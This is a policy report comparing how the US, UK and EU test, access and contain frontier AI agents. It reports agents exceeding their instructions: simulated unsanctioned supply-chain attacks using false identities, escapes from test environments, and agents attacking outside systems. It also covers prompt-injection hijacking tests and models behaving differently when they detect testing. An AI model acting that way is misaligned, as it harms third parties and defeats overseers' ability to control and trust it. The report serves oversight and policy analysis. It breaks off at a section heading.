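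On 5 May 2026 CAISI, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for pre-release evaluations and other research (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). Meta had still not signed up by late June, when the White House was publicly urging it to submit its models (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*). CAISI has no power to compel a company to take part.

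CAISI's job overlaps with the NSA's under the June order. The NSA judges cyber capabilities through a classified process, while CAISI leads unclassified evaluations that also cover biological and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. That title is CAISI's new official name, which follows an order of 29 September that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout the executive branch, according to the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* page.

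The June order does not mention CAISI, and its section on frontier models lists NIST only as one of several bodies to consult. Gizmodo's *White House defangs AI testing unit at the worst possible time* describes a fight inside the White House over who reviews models and how much the public learns about the reviews. Citing *The Wall Street Journal*, it reports that officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they implement the order.

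CAISI had not resumed publishing by November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. It also had no permanent head. The administration had hired and fired one director within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that political appointees could alter or tone down findings that embarrass the industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and perhaps more money. CAISI's uncertain future makes it an awkward partner for developers, who have to trust it with their most valuable product.

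CAISI can test a model with downloadable weights without anyone's agreement. For example, it has assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. But it usually gets access to such models only when they are released to the public.

The latest American commitments are also voluntary and rely on private auditors. In early December, six companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta agreed with the White House task force to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. None of the five commitments Stan lists gives government officials access to a model.

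### British access by agreement

AISI has to negotiate for access, so the developer decides how early the institute gets a model and whether it can test a version with fewer safeguards. In late 2024, AISI and its American counterpart published joint evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which the companies had shared before release. Developers benefit from this testing because AISI's specialists look for flaws that the company's own staff may have missed.

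The British government has presented AISI's work as an alternative to requiring prior approval. In February 2026, before the incidents with agents, Baroness Chakrabarti asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, which regulators could stop a company from deploying an AI system (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). Narayan's main example was a set of legal conditions for automated decision-making. In most other areas, he said, regulators check compliance after release.

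Chakrabarti then pointed out that medicines, unlike AI, need approval before anyone can sell them. Narayan answered that AISI assesses models before release and helps developers reduce the risks, and that this, combined with later enforcement, seemed to him "an appropriate starting position". But a medicines regulator can keep a dangerous drug off the market, whereas developers decide what to do about any dangerous flaws AISI finds.

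Narayan's October statement to Parliament used the word "retain", which suggests that ministers thought Britain might lose even this access. The talks with developers and the US government had taken place at several events, including a gathering the King held at Dumfries House in Scotland and the United Nations General Assembly in New York.

The talks seem to have worked, at least for a while. By the time of the statement, AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Narayan did not say how long before release AISI received Argon, which version it received or whether Google had promised to fix any problems AISI found.

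Britain had to talk to the US government as well as to the companies, probably because of the June order. Under that order, the US government helps select the trusted partners that get early access to a covered model. Axios reported in August that it was unclear whether a foreign government could be one of them, and in October Conner was still asking whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments at all. Even if AISI qualifies as a trusted partner, it would get access only after US officials.

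The Commons business committee said that one gap in Britain's rules is that the government has no statutory power to access models before release. With such a power, the government would not have to renegotiate access whenever a company or an American administration changed its mind, and companies that refused access could be penalised.

Ministers have not ruled out a law on access, but they have not committed to one. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech at Imperial College London on the day of his statement, Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Reynolds later rejected compulsory testing, so such a law looks unlikely for now.

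### What the AI Office can demand

In the EU, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed the computation threshold or will cross it. Developers plan large training runs well in advance, so this notice can arrive months before release. The provider must also keep technical documentation, including details of the model's design, training data and safety test results, and give it to the AI Office on request.

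Companies that have signed the Code of Practice also promise to give the AI Office their safety framework, a plan for assessing and reducing systemic risks, within five working days of adopting it. By the time a model goes on the market, they also send a report on the risks they found, how they tested for them and why they consider the release acceptable. In some circumstances the full report can follow up to 15 working days later. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code. Meta declined to sign in 2025. Companies that haven't signed must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

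The AI Office therefore learns early that a large model exists but may see little evidence about its dangers until around the day of release. It can use two powers in the AI Act to get more.

Article 91 lets the Commission demand the provider's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, which could settle the matter without a formal request. A formal request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for false or misleading answers. The Commission can also fine a provider that does not reply.

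Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself if the provider's information is not enough to judge compliance, or if the Office needs to investigate systemic risks, for example after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Office must first consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. It can demand access through an API (the connection through which other software uses a model) or by other technical means, including source code, and can fine a provider that refuses. Neither the American order nor British policy on frontier models contains anything comparable.

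Neither article requires an examination before release, and these powers may not cover unreleased models, because it is unclear whether the Act does. The Commission told Soares (2026), for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks begins with a model's large pre-training run and lasts until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no clear consensus, because the Act is product legislation that focuses on when a product goes on the market. A company that hopes to sell its next model in Europe would probably answer the Office's questions anyway, but it might resist handing over an unreleased model.

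Before enforcement began in August, the Commission had to negotiate access to models, much as Britain does. It confirmed on 1 June that it had reached an agreement on access to Anthropic's Mythos model, which had launched in April, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 providers before Soares's article of 21 September. It asked how they protect their models from security threats, whether they allow independent external testing and how they monitor models after release. Separately, it asked providers that had not published summaries of their training data to be more open.

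These were sensible questions to begin with, although the first seems to concern attacks on models more than attacks by them. The answers are only the companies' own accounts of what they do, and the AI Office would have to use Article 92 to check them against the models.

Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, wrote that information requests alone were not enough to enforce the AI Act. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, considers the AI Office's legal powers sufficient but told Soares that it needs more political backing, resources and technical expertise. The Office would gain little from ordering access to a frontier model if it did not have the staff to test the model.

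### Goodwill or compulsion?

Supporters of voluntary access expect developers to share models earlier, and discuss them more frankly, than any law could make them. A developer can invite testers in while a model is unfinished, give them a version without safeguards and talk openly about awkward results. If the same testers could also fine the company, its lawyers would want to review every answer before it was given.

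Experience partly supports this view. In 2024, the British and American institutes were already testing models before release, while the EU's duties for general-purpose models did not yet apply. Voluntary access can also cover a model that nobody plans to sell, such as the one behind most of the activity at Hugging Face. The American 30-day period is counted back from the release date, so it never starts for such a model, and the EU's powers over it are in dispute. But OpenAI could invite AISI or CAISI to examine such a model at any time.

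Voluntary access is not always early. American officials asked for models that were almost ready for release, and the Commission got access to Mythos only after its launch. Voluntary access may also make testers less frank. AISI's staff know that if they publicly criticised one model, its developer could refuse to share the next.

The main objection to voluntary access is that developers can withdraw it. They have the strongest reason to do so when they expect bad results or are racing a rival to release, which is also when an outside check is most valuable. Britain's talks in the autumn show how insecure the arrangement is. When they began, the government was unsure whether it could see the next models, although several developers had already admitted that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

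A British law could penalise a company that refused to cooperate, but it could not lift an American restriction on sharing models with foreign governments. A developer given conflicting orders by the British and American governments would probably obey the American one and launch late in Britain, or not at all. An American ban would cause difficulties even for the EU, which has a larger market.

Still, a government can combine voluntary cooperation with compulsory powers. The AI Act's structured dialogue lets the AI Office seek cooperation before using its formal powers. Britain could give AISI a similar power to use only if a developer refuses a reasonable request. Developers that already share their models would have little to fear from it, so they would be less likely to respond by leaving. Reynolds's worry about losing access is a stronger argument against compulsory tests for every release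 than against this reserve power. The EU's experience may eventually show whether compulsory powers make developers less open, but by early December the Commission had been able to enforce its powers for only four months.

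## What the tests measure and who checks the results

Officials and outside researchers with access to a model run evaluations, which are structured tests of what an agent can do or tends to do. The EU's Code of Practice lists the risks that a company has to test for, while American and British testers mostly choose which risks to test. In all three jurisdictions, developers still produce most of the evidence, and outsiders have only recently begun to check it from inside the companies.

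### The parts of an evaluation

An evaluation starts with a set of tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or booking a hotel when a web page contains hidden instructions to do something else. The testers give the model tools, a budget of time or money, and a harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. Irene Solaiman, the chief policy officer of Hugging Face, has pointed out that a better harness can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A score therefore measures the whole agent, and a poor harness can lead testers to underestimate the model.

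Language models do not act the same way every time, so testers repeat each task. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts, and the attempts are independent of each other, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

An agent that succeeds 5% of the time has a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts. The 64% matters more to an attacker who can easily retry, so a report that gives only the average success rate can make an agent look safer than it is.

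Scoring is easy when the agent's task is to retrieve a hidden flag. It is harder when the score depends on whether an action went beyond the instructions, and testers often have another language model judge that. Some testers also compare agents with people. METR, for example, times skilled professionals on its tasks and uses those times to work out the task length at which a model fails half the time.

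### Ability to carry out cyberattacks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the results of its hardest cyber test on 1 December. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network that an agent has to break into without human help. AISI built the network in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK government's cyber defence body. AISI had planted a way into the network for an easier test, which a model first completed in April, but it did not plant one in this network.

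OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 of its attempts. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 attempts that ran to the end, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median cost of a success was about $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. Some news reports compare this with five months of human work, which Thesis9 notes is the time AISI's staff spent building the network. Nobody has published a time for human attackers.

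The conditions favoured the models in some ways. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup mistake gave the agents more initial access than AISI intended, though it did not give them any passwords. But AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because a longer run or a better harness might achieve more.

Irregular, the security firm whose test environment let Gemini onto the open web, had also tested GPT-6 Astra. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 100% at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's average for evading detection was only 52%, about the same as Sol's. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

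That last finding matters because OpenAI's highest cybersecurity risk level, "Critical", depends on whether a model can attack hardened targets. OpenAI applies it to a model that can develop working attacks on many hardened critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. In AISI's view, its results support the Critical rating OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra. Zero Energy follows many standard defensive practices, but Irregular's toughest targets were evidently harder to attack. OpenAI wrote the threshold itself, and no regulator has set a common one.

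### Resistance to hijacking

To test whether outsiders can hijack an agent, evaluators give it an ordinary job and plant malicious instructions in the material it reads. CAISI did this in an evaluation, published in September 2025, of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It ran 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, on three DeepSeek models and four American ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow the planted instructions as agents using the American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details.

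The ratio helps a buyer choose between two suppliers but does not show that the better one is safe. A CAISI experiment from January 2025 shows how much an attack's success rate depends on the attacker's effort. The best existing attacks hijacked an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11% of the time, while attacks that the testers designed for that model worked 81% of the time. The model is long out of date, but tests that use well-known attacks still mainly measure resistance to those attacks.

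CAISI also repeated each attack 25 times, which raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If the attempts had been independent, the formula above would have given a rate close to 100%. Presumably some tasks were easy to hijack and others almost impossible, so a single average doesn't show the cases a company most needs to know about.

In 2025, AISI co-sponsored a public competition in which a large number of people made 1.8 million attempts to hijack agents based on 22 models. Only about 3% succeeded, but nearly all the agents carried out most of the forbidden actions within 100 tries.

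### Tendency to exceed instructions

The newest of these tests, and the most relevant to the incidents of 2026, measures whether an agent will exceed its instructions. The AI Security Institute's (AISI) *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a test run before the model's public release. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they rely on, as the malicious packages at RubyGems could have done. AISI asked GPT-6 Astra to complete a cyber evaluation and watched whether it would attack targets outside the exercise. Other language models simulated the entire environment, so no action affected a real system. AISI switched off the filters that would normally block such activity.

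Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* that GPT-6 Astra carried out attacks in 29.2% of the simulations. It created false identities and submitted malicious code to simulated open-source projects. GPT-5.6 Sol and the older GPT-5.5 did this less often.

In OpenAI's own tests, by contrast, GPT-6 Astra misbehaved less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. After the Hugging Face incident, the company built a test with a decoy to see whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would exceed its assigned scope. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, Sol did so in 48.2% of cases without its production safeguards and Astra in none. OpenAI also simulated 54,218 tasks from its internal use of its coding agent, Codex. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour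 by Astra, against 73 for Sol.

So Astra did better than Sol in OpenAI's tests and worse in the government's. Both sets of results can be correct because the scenarios differed. OpenAI may have trained the new model to behave well in the kind of situation that caused trouble at Hugging Face without removing the broader tendency, although nothing published proves this. A regulator that saw only OpenAI's figures would have concluded that the problem was largely solved.

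### Why a passed test is weak evidence

A test that finds no misbehaviour cannot rule out rare failures. If testers see none in n independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 1,000 clean runs, the rate could be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, a developer that launched 30,000 agents, roughly the scale of OpenAI's test in July, might see about 90 of them misbehave. Astra's 34 flags in the Codex simulation amount to one for every 1,600 tasks. A single user would rarely see one at that rate, but a company that runs agents all day would see them regularly.

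Testers can also miss abilities that a model has. METR (2026) ran 38 of its hardest software tasks on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before release and could not estimate an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR needed harder tasks, which take time and money to build. AISI meant its Zero Energy test to stay difficult for a while, but models solved it the first time AISI used it. Failing a test does not prove that a model lacks an ability, and AISI says that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompting.

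Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. Apollo Research, a safety organisation that studies whether models deceive their developers, found in joint work with OpenAI that this awareness affects how they behave. A model may act more carefully if it treats the test as a check on its behaviour, or more recklessly if it treats the exercise as unreal, so both good and bad results in a simulation are open to doubt. More realistic tests would help, but they could let an agent reach a real system, as happened repeatedly in 2026. AISI has published an incident report about unsanctioned behaviour during its own cyber testing. Its fully simulated test avoided the danger of reaching a real system but was less realistic.

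Tests can also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on company procedures that a model's test scores don't measure, such as whether monitoring covers every agent and how staff respond to an alarm. In June, for example, OpenAI staff had an alert and let the test continue.

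### What the EU requires and what others choose to test

The Code of Practice takes some of these problems into account. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter must assess four risks for every general-purpose model with systemic risk:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyber offence, meaning large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

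Providers must also look for other systemic risks their models might pose. The code lists characteristics to consider, including tendencies to disregard the law and to collude with other AI systems. Both fit the agents at Hugging Face fairly well. Hijacking is not one of the four risks, though a provider should consider how easily someone can remove a model's safeguards.

The code requires evaluations that at least match the state of the art. Testers must try to bring out a model's full abilities, using a harness and budget that match what a realistic attacker would have, and guard against a model that deliberately underperforms. They need access to the versions of the model with the fewest safeguards. They also need enough time, which the code suggests should be at least 20 working days in most cases. Lighter tests should be run at set points during development.

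A signatory must also have qualified, independent outside evaluators test the model, unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already passed a full assessment or the signatory searched early and found nobody suitable. The signatory gives the AI Office any available reports from these evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows. The second exception could matter a good deal because few organisations have the skills for this work, and several companies use the same ones.

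No American or British law contains an equivalent list. AISI tests models' cyber, chemical and biological abilities, the strength of their safeguards and, as in its September test, their tendency to exceed instructions. AISI can add a test within weeks of an incident, whereas the EU has to interpret or revise a code, but AISI can also drop a test.

CAISI concentrates on risks to national security. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration also told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, which explains why it chose DeepSeek. The three jurisdictions differ most clearly on loss of control. Signatories of the EU code have to assess this risk and AISI chooses to, but the classified US process under the June order covers only cyber capabilities.

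California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to explain how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, though the law does not require them to use any.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testing predates all of these rules. OpenAI has let independent groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4, in 2023. Until recently, such groups usually connected to a model over the internet and relied on the company for everything else. After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give a team of outside evaluators continuous access similar to that of employees, and OpenAI's Sam Altman then made a similar promise.

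Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that METR had begun work under the new arrangement. Six METR employees have desks and equipment at the company and can use its internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in predefined categories, and it decides what belongs in them.

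METR had worked under much tighter terms shortly before. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have blocked publication, though it removed nothing. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how far AI is speeding up the company's research, states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that the redactions mattered, but readers have to trust its judgement on much of the reasoning.

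OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each of the four organisations has a narrower task:

| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the company's controls, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; some findings published |
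| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run by trial and reward | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; one public report |

The assessors have been unusually open about their limits. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain these limits an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but cannot request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. According to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversation with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

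Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce does not have access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access, though Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refuses. Transluce takes no payment.

Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but under its terms it cannot publish any results about such models. The public would learn nothing from Transluce about a model like the one behind most of the activity at Hugging Face. The full findings go to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which is independent of the company's managers but has no duty to inform a regulator.

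Sydney Von Arx, who founded Nightingale, the group that traced the RubyGems attack to OpenAI, criticised the programme in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that only two of the assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls well short of what Altman promised.

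There are doubts about Anthropic's arrangement too. A month before METR's team moved in, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too small and too close to the company, and that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority METR had. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments but does accept free access to models.

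Anthropic has compared METR's team to the examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison overstates METR's authority, because a bank examiner works for a regulator with legal powers and the bank cannot remove the examiner. METR can embarrass Anthropic, which has some value, but cannot order it to change anything. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence. Public funding and a legal right to stay would partly address Gyges's objections.

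### Verification in Britain

The Commons business committee wants someone independent to verify companies' safety claims. Verification differs from testing because a verifier checks whether a company's account of its own work is true. For example, if OpenAI had said in June that its test agents could not reach the internet, a verifier could have inspected the network and the monitoring records without testing the model.

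The government agrees with the idea in principle. In October, five weeks before the committee reported, Narayan told Parliament that Britain could not rely solely on the companies to assess their own risks, and that the government would explore how British expertise in hardware could help. Hardware might, for instance, keep a hard-to-falsify record of how much computation a data centre has used, but it could not show whether an agent follows its instructions.

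The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) defines verification more broadly, as checking claims about how companies have developed, tested and assessed their systems. It promises details of support for this work "in the coming months". Burnham has also endorsed independent verification, but neither he nor Narayan has proposed legally requiring developers to submit to it.

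## Keeping agents contained during training, testing and internal use

Containment means the technical and organisational limits that keep an agent inside the environment and permissions its developer chose. No law in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom specifies how a developer must contain an agent before release. The EU may already require containment in general terms, but lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to a model that nobody has put on sale. California requires the largest developers to write and follow a plan for the risks of internal use. The United Kingdom has only general laws against hacking, under which liability depends on what a person knew and intended.

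### When the EU's duties begin

Under Article 55 of the AI Act, a company whose general-purpose model poses a systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk, and the Act's preamble expects it to do so throughout the model's lifecycle. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) define the lifecycle as starting with the large pre-training run, the main stage of training, in which a model gains its general abilities from a huge amount of data. Small experimental runs beforehand do not count. The provider has to keep assessing the risks from the start of that large run until the model is retired, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions.

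The guidelines also define "model" broadly, so that everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run counts as the same model, whether the work happens before or after release. A research version that never leaves the company would therefore have the same legal status as the public version if both came from the same run.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so a developer that relies on a narrower reading of the Act risks a court case. The Commission sees no need for new rules. In September a spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards, Soares reports.

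### The AI Act as product law

The opposing view is based on Article 2, which defines the Act's scope. The article covers providers that place AI systems on the EU market or put them into service, which includes supplying them for their own use in the EU. It covers providers of general-purpose models only if they place those models on the EU market. Article 3(63) also defines general-purpose models to exclude those used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act's scope before a model or system goes on the market or into service.

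The European Commission's explanations only partly support this view. Its *General FAQ* says companies must comply if they are "providers placing such a model on the Union market". But it counts a model as placed on the market even when a company uses it only internally, if that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU.

The two positions are easier to reconcile for a model that eventually goes on sale. Once a company releases it in the EU, the company is a provider and can be made to answer for how it managed the risks from pre-training onwards. A model that the company keeps to itself is the harder case. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a legal analysis from Apollo Research, sets out several arguments that the Act can cover such a model. The most persuasive has four steps:

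1. A model that a company connects to tools and permissions becomes part of an AI system.
2. A company that supplies the system to its own staff in the EU puts it into service.
3. Under the Act's preamble, a provider that builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service has also placed the model on the market.
4. The systemic-risk duties therefore apply to the model, even though no customer has used it.

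Pistillo adds that the alternative would be strange, because the Act would then cover in-house systems built on narrow, less capable models but not those built on the most capable general-purpose ones.

Even on this argument, the preamble exempts internal work that is inessential and affects nobody's rights. A coding agent that writes much of a developer's commercial software could well count as essential, but an agent that organises the company's meetings would not. The argument's second step also depends on where the agent is used. If an American company's staff use an agent only in California, the company could fall outside the Act unless someone uses the agent's output in the EU. Pistillo gives the example of a company that sends an agent's research results to its European staff.

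The argument also concerns internal use rather than testing. A summary of the analysis by Apollo Research accepts that the Act does not cover work before any deployment, internal or external, including pre-training and later training. Even a strong case for covering unreleased models therefore leaves out the stage at which most of the 2026 incidents happened.

### Both readings applied to an escape

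Suppose an American developer's agent escapes its test environment and gets into a hospital server in Lyon. The table shows whether the developer had systemic-risk duties at that moment, assuming the model exceeds the EU's computation threshold.

| Model | Lifecycle reading | Product-law reading |
|---|---|---|
| Still in training, later sold in the EU | Yes, since the start of pre-training | No, duties begin with the sale |
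| Unreleased version of a model already on sale in the EU | Yes, because both versions are one model | Disputed, because the version is still in testing |
| Never meant for sale, escapes during a test | Probably not | No |
| Never meant for sale, escapes during daily use by staff in the EU | Yes, if the work is essential to a product or affects people's rights | No, unless putting the agent into service counts as placing the model on the market |

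The third row seems to fit the Hugging Face case best, because OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage. The Commission's best response would be to argue that the case belongs in the second row. Under the guidelines, that model and one on sale in the EU would count as a single model if OpenAI had developed both from the same pre-training run.

A regulator could also argue that the exemption in Article 2(8) does not apply, because it excludes testing in real-world conditions. An agent inside a hospital's server is clearly operating in the real world, but the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial that a provider runs outside the laboratory to gather data, and nobody planned the escape as a trial. Alternatively, the regulator could argue that the model affected the rights of the hospital's patients. The developer would reply that the patients had nothing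 to do with its internal process and that the harm was an accident.

The lifecycle reading serves the Act's purpose better, but the wording of Article 2(8) favours the developer when the model has only been in testing. The EU would then have weaker rules for tests than for daily use by staff, even though developers often switch off safeguards during tests.

### Security measures in the Code of Practice

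Article 55 also requires adequate cybersecurity for a model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, turned this duty into specific measures for companies that sign the code. Each signatory sets a "Security Goal", which names the kinds of attacker it intends to withstand, including outsiders and its own employees. To reach that goal, it agrees to:

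- keep a register of every device and location that holds a copy of the model's weights, and encrypt those copies
- give access to unreleased weights only to the people and software that need it, and check the list at least every six months
- isolate models in sandboxes, such as virtual machines
- install tools that detect intruders on all networks and devices, and have a security team respond to their alerts
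- attack its own defences frequently, and bring in outside reviewers if its staff lack the expertise

A signatory can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same aim. The security commitment does not apply to a model if someone else has already released a more capable one for anyone to download, because protecting the weaker model from theft would achieve little.

The July 2025 code was far-sighted in treating the model itself as a possible insider threat that might copy itself out of the company or sabotage the training of other models. But the sandbox in this part of the code is meant to keep the model's weights from leaving. In the Hugging Face attack, the model stayed on OpenAI's computers while the agents sent commands out through a package store. A developer could therefore protect its weights very well and still fail to prevent its agents from attacking third parties.

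The code's rules on accepting risk are a better basis for a containment duty. A signatory may continue to develop or use a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must add safeguards and reassess the risks before continuing. One of those risks is loss of control, which the code defines as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Staff arguably can't reliably direct a swarm of agents that ignores the limits of its task, even if they can still shut it down.

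However, each company writes its own criteria for what is acceptable, and it doesn't have to do a full assessment until shortly before the model goes on the market. Lighter checks are enough earlier in development. The AI Office does get one early view of a company's plans, because a signatory has to finalise its safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model. For a large training run, that deadline can fall during training.

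The Commission could also be more specific about what it expects. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that regulators should clarify which safeguards they can demand, perhaps including limits on internet access until a developer has fixed a safety problem. Pandit warned that without such demands, a provider can simply say it has shut down one model and moved on to another.

### California and New York

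In a Brennan Center for Justice analysis, *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases. California's SB 53 does this more clearly than the EU's AI Act because, as Pistillo points out, it expressly requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models.

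These developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they do so, including how they handle the risk that a model evades the company's oversight, and how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering. They must also review their risk assessments before using a model extensively inside the company. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of internal use. The public has no right to see these summaries.

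The act's definition of catastrophic risk limits what these measures can achieve. It covers only the risk of a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition includes cyberattacks by a model without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, which describes the 2026 incidents well, but none of them came close to causing that much harm. A developer could therefore follow a sound plan for preventing catastrophes and pay little attention to its agents breaking into a software library.

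SB 53 also sets no minimum standard of containment. A company that promises strict isolation is more likely to face a penalty for breaking its promise than one that describes its sandboxes vaguely. Publication partly offsets this incentive to be vague, because customers, journalists and rival firms can compare the frameworks. The EU's code goes further by asking signatories for measures that match the state of the art.

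New York's amended RAISE Act follows the Californian model. From January 2027, it will require large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Companies can meet the American and European expectations with largely the same paperwork. METR (2025) wrote a template framework that combines the EU code with SB 53 and has a separate part for reports on the risks of internal use.

### No federal rule for test environments

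No federal statute or regulation sets standards for the environments in which private companies train and test AI models. The voluntary framework under the June order covers preparations for a model's release, so it gives officials no say over experiments conducted months earlier. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, prohibits intentionally accessing other people's computers without authorisation, but it contains no requirements for how a company builds a sandbox. The Federal Trade Commission could act against a company whose statements to customers about security were misleading.

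*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would fill this gap with a common scale of hazards covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Federal agencies and national laboratories would define the levels and the safeguards each requires, and independent examiners inside the companies would check the safeguards. The proposal draws on the government's existing classifications of nuclear facilities and of laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

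The comparison with laboratories suits containment well, because a laboratory needs the right safeguards before an experiment starts, whether or not it ever sells anything. But a laboratory usually knows which germ it is handling, while an AI developer learns what a new model can do partly from the tests it has to contain. The developer would therefore have to choose a level of protection based on forecasts and earlier models, and err on the side of caution.

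### British law and intrusions that nobody intended

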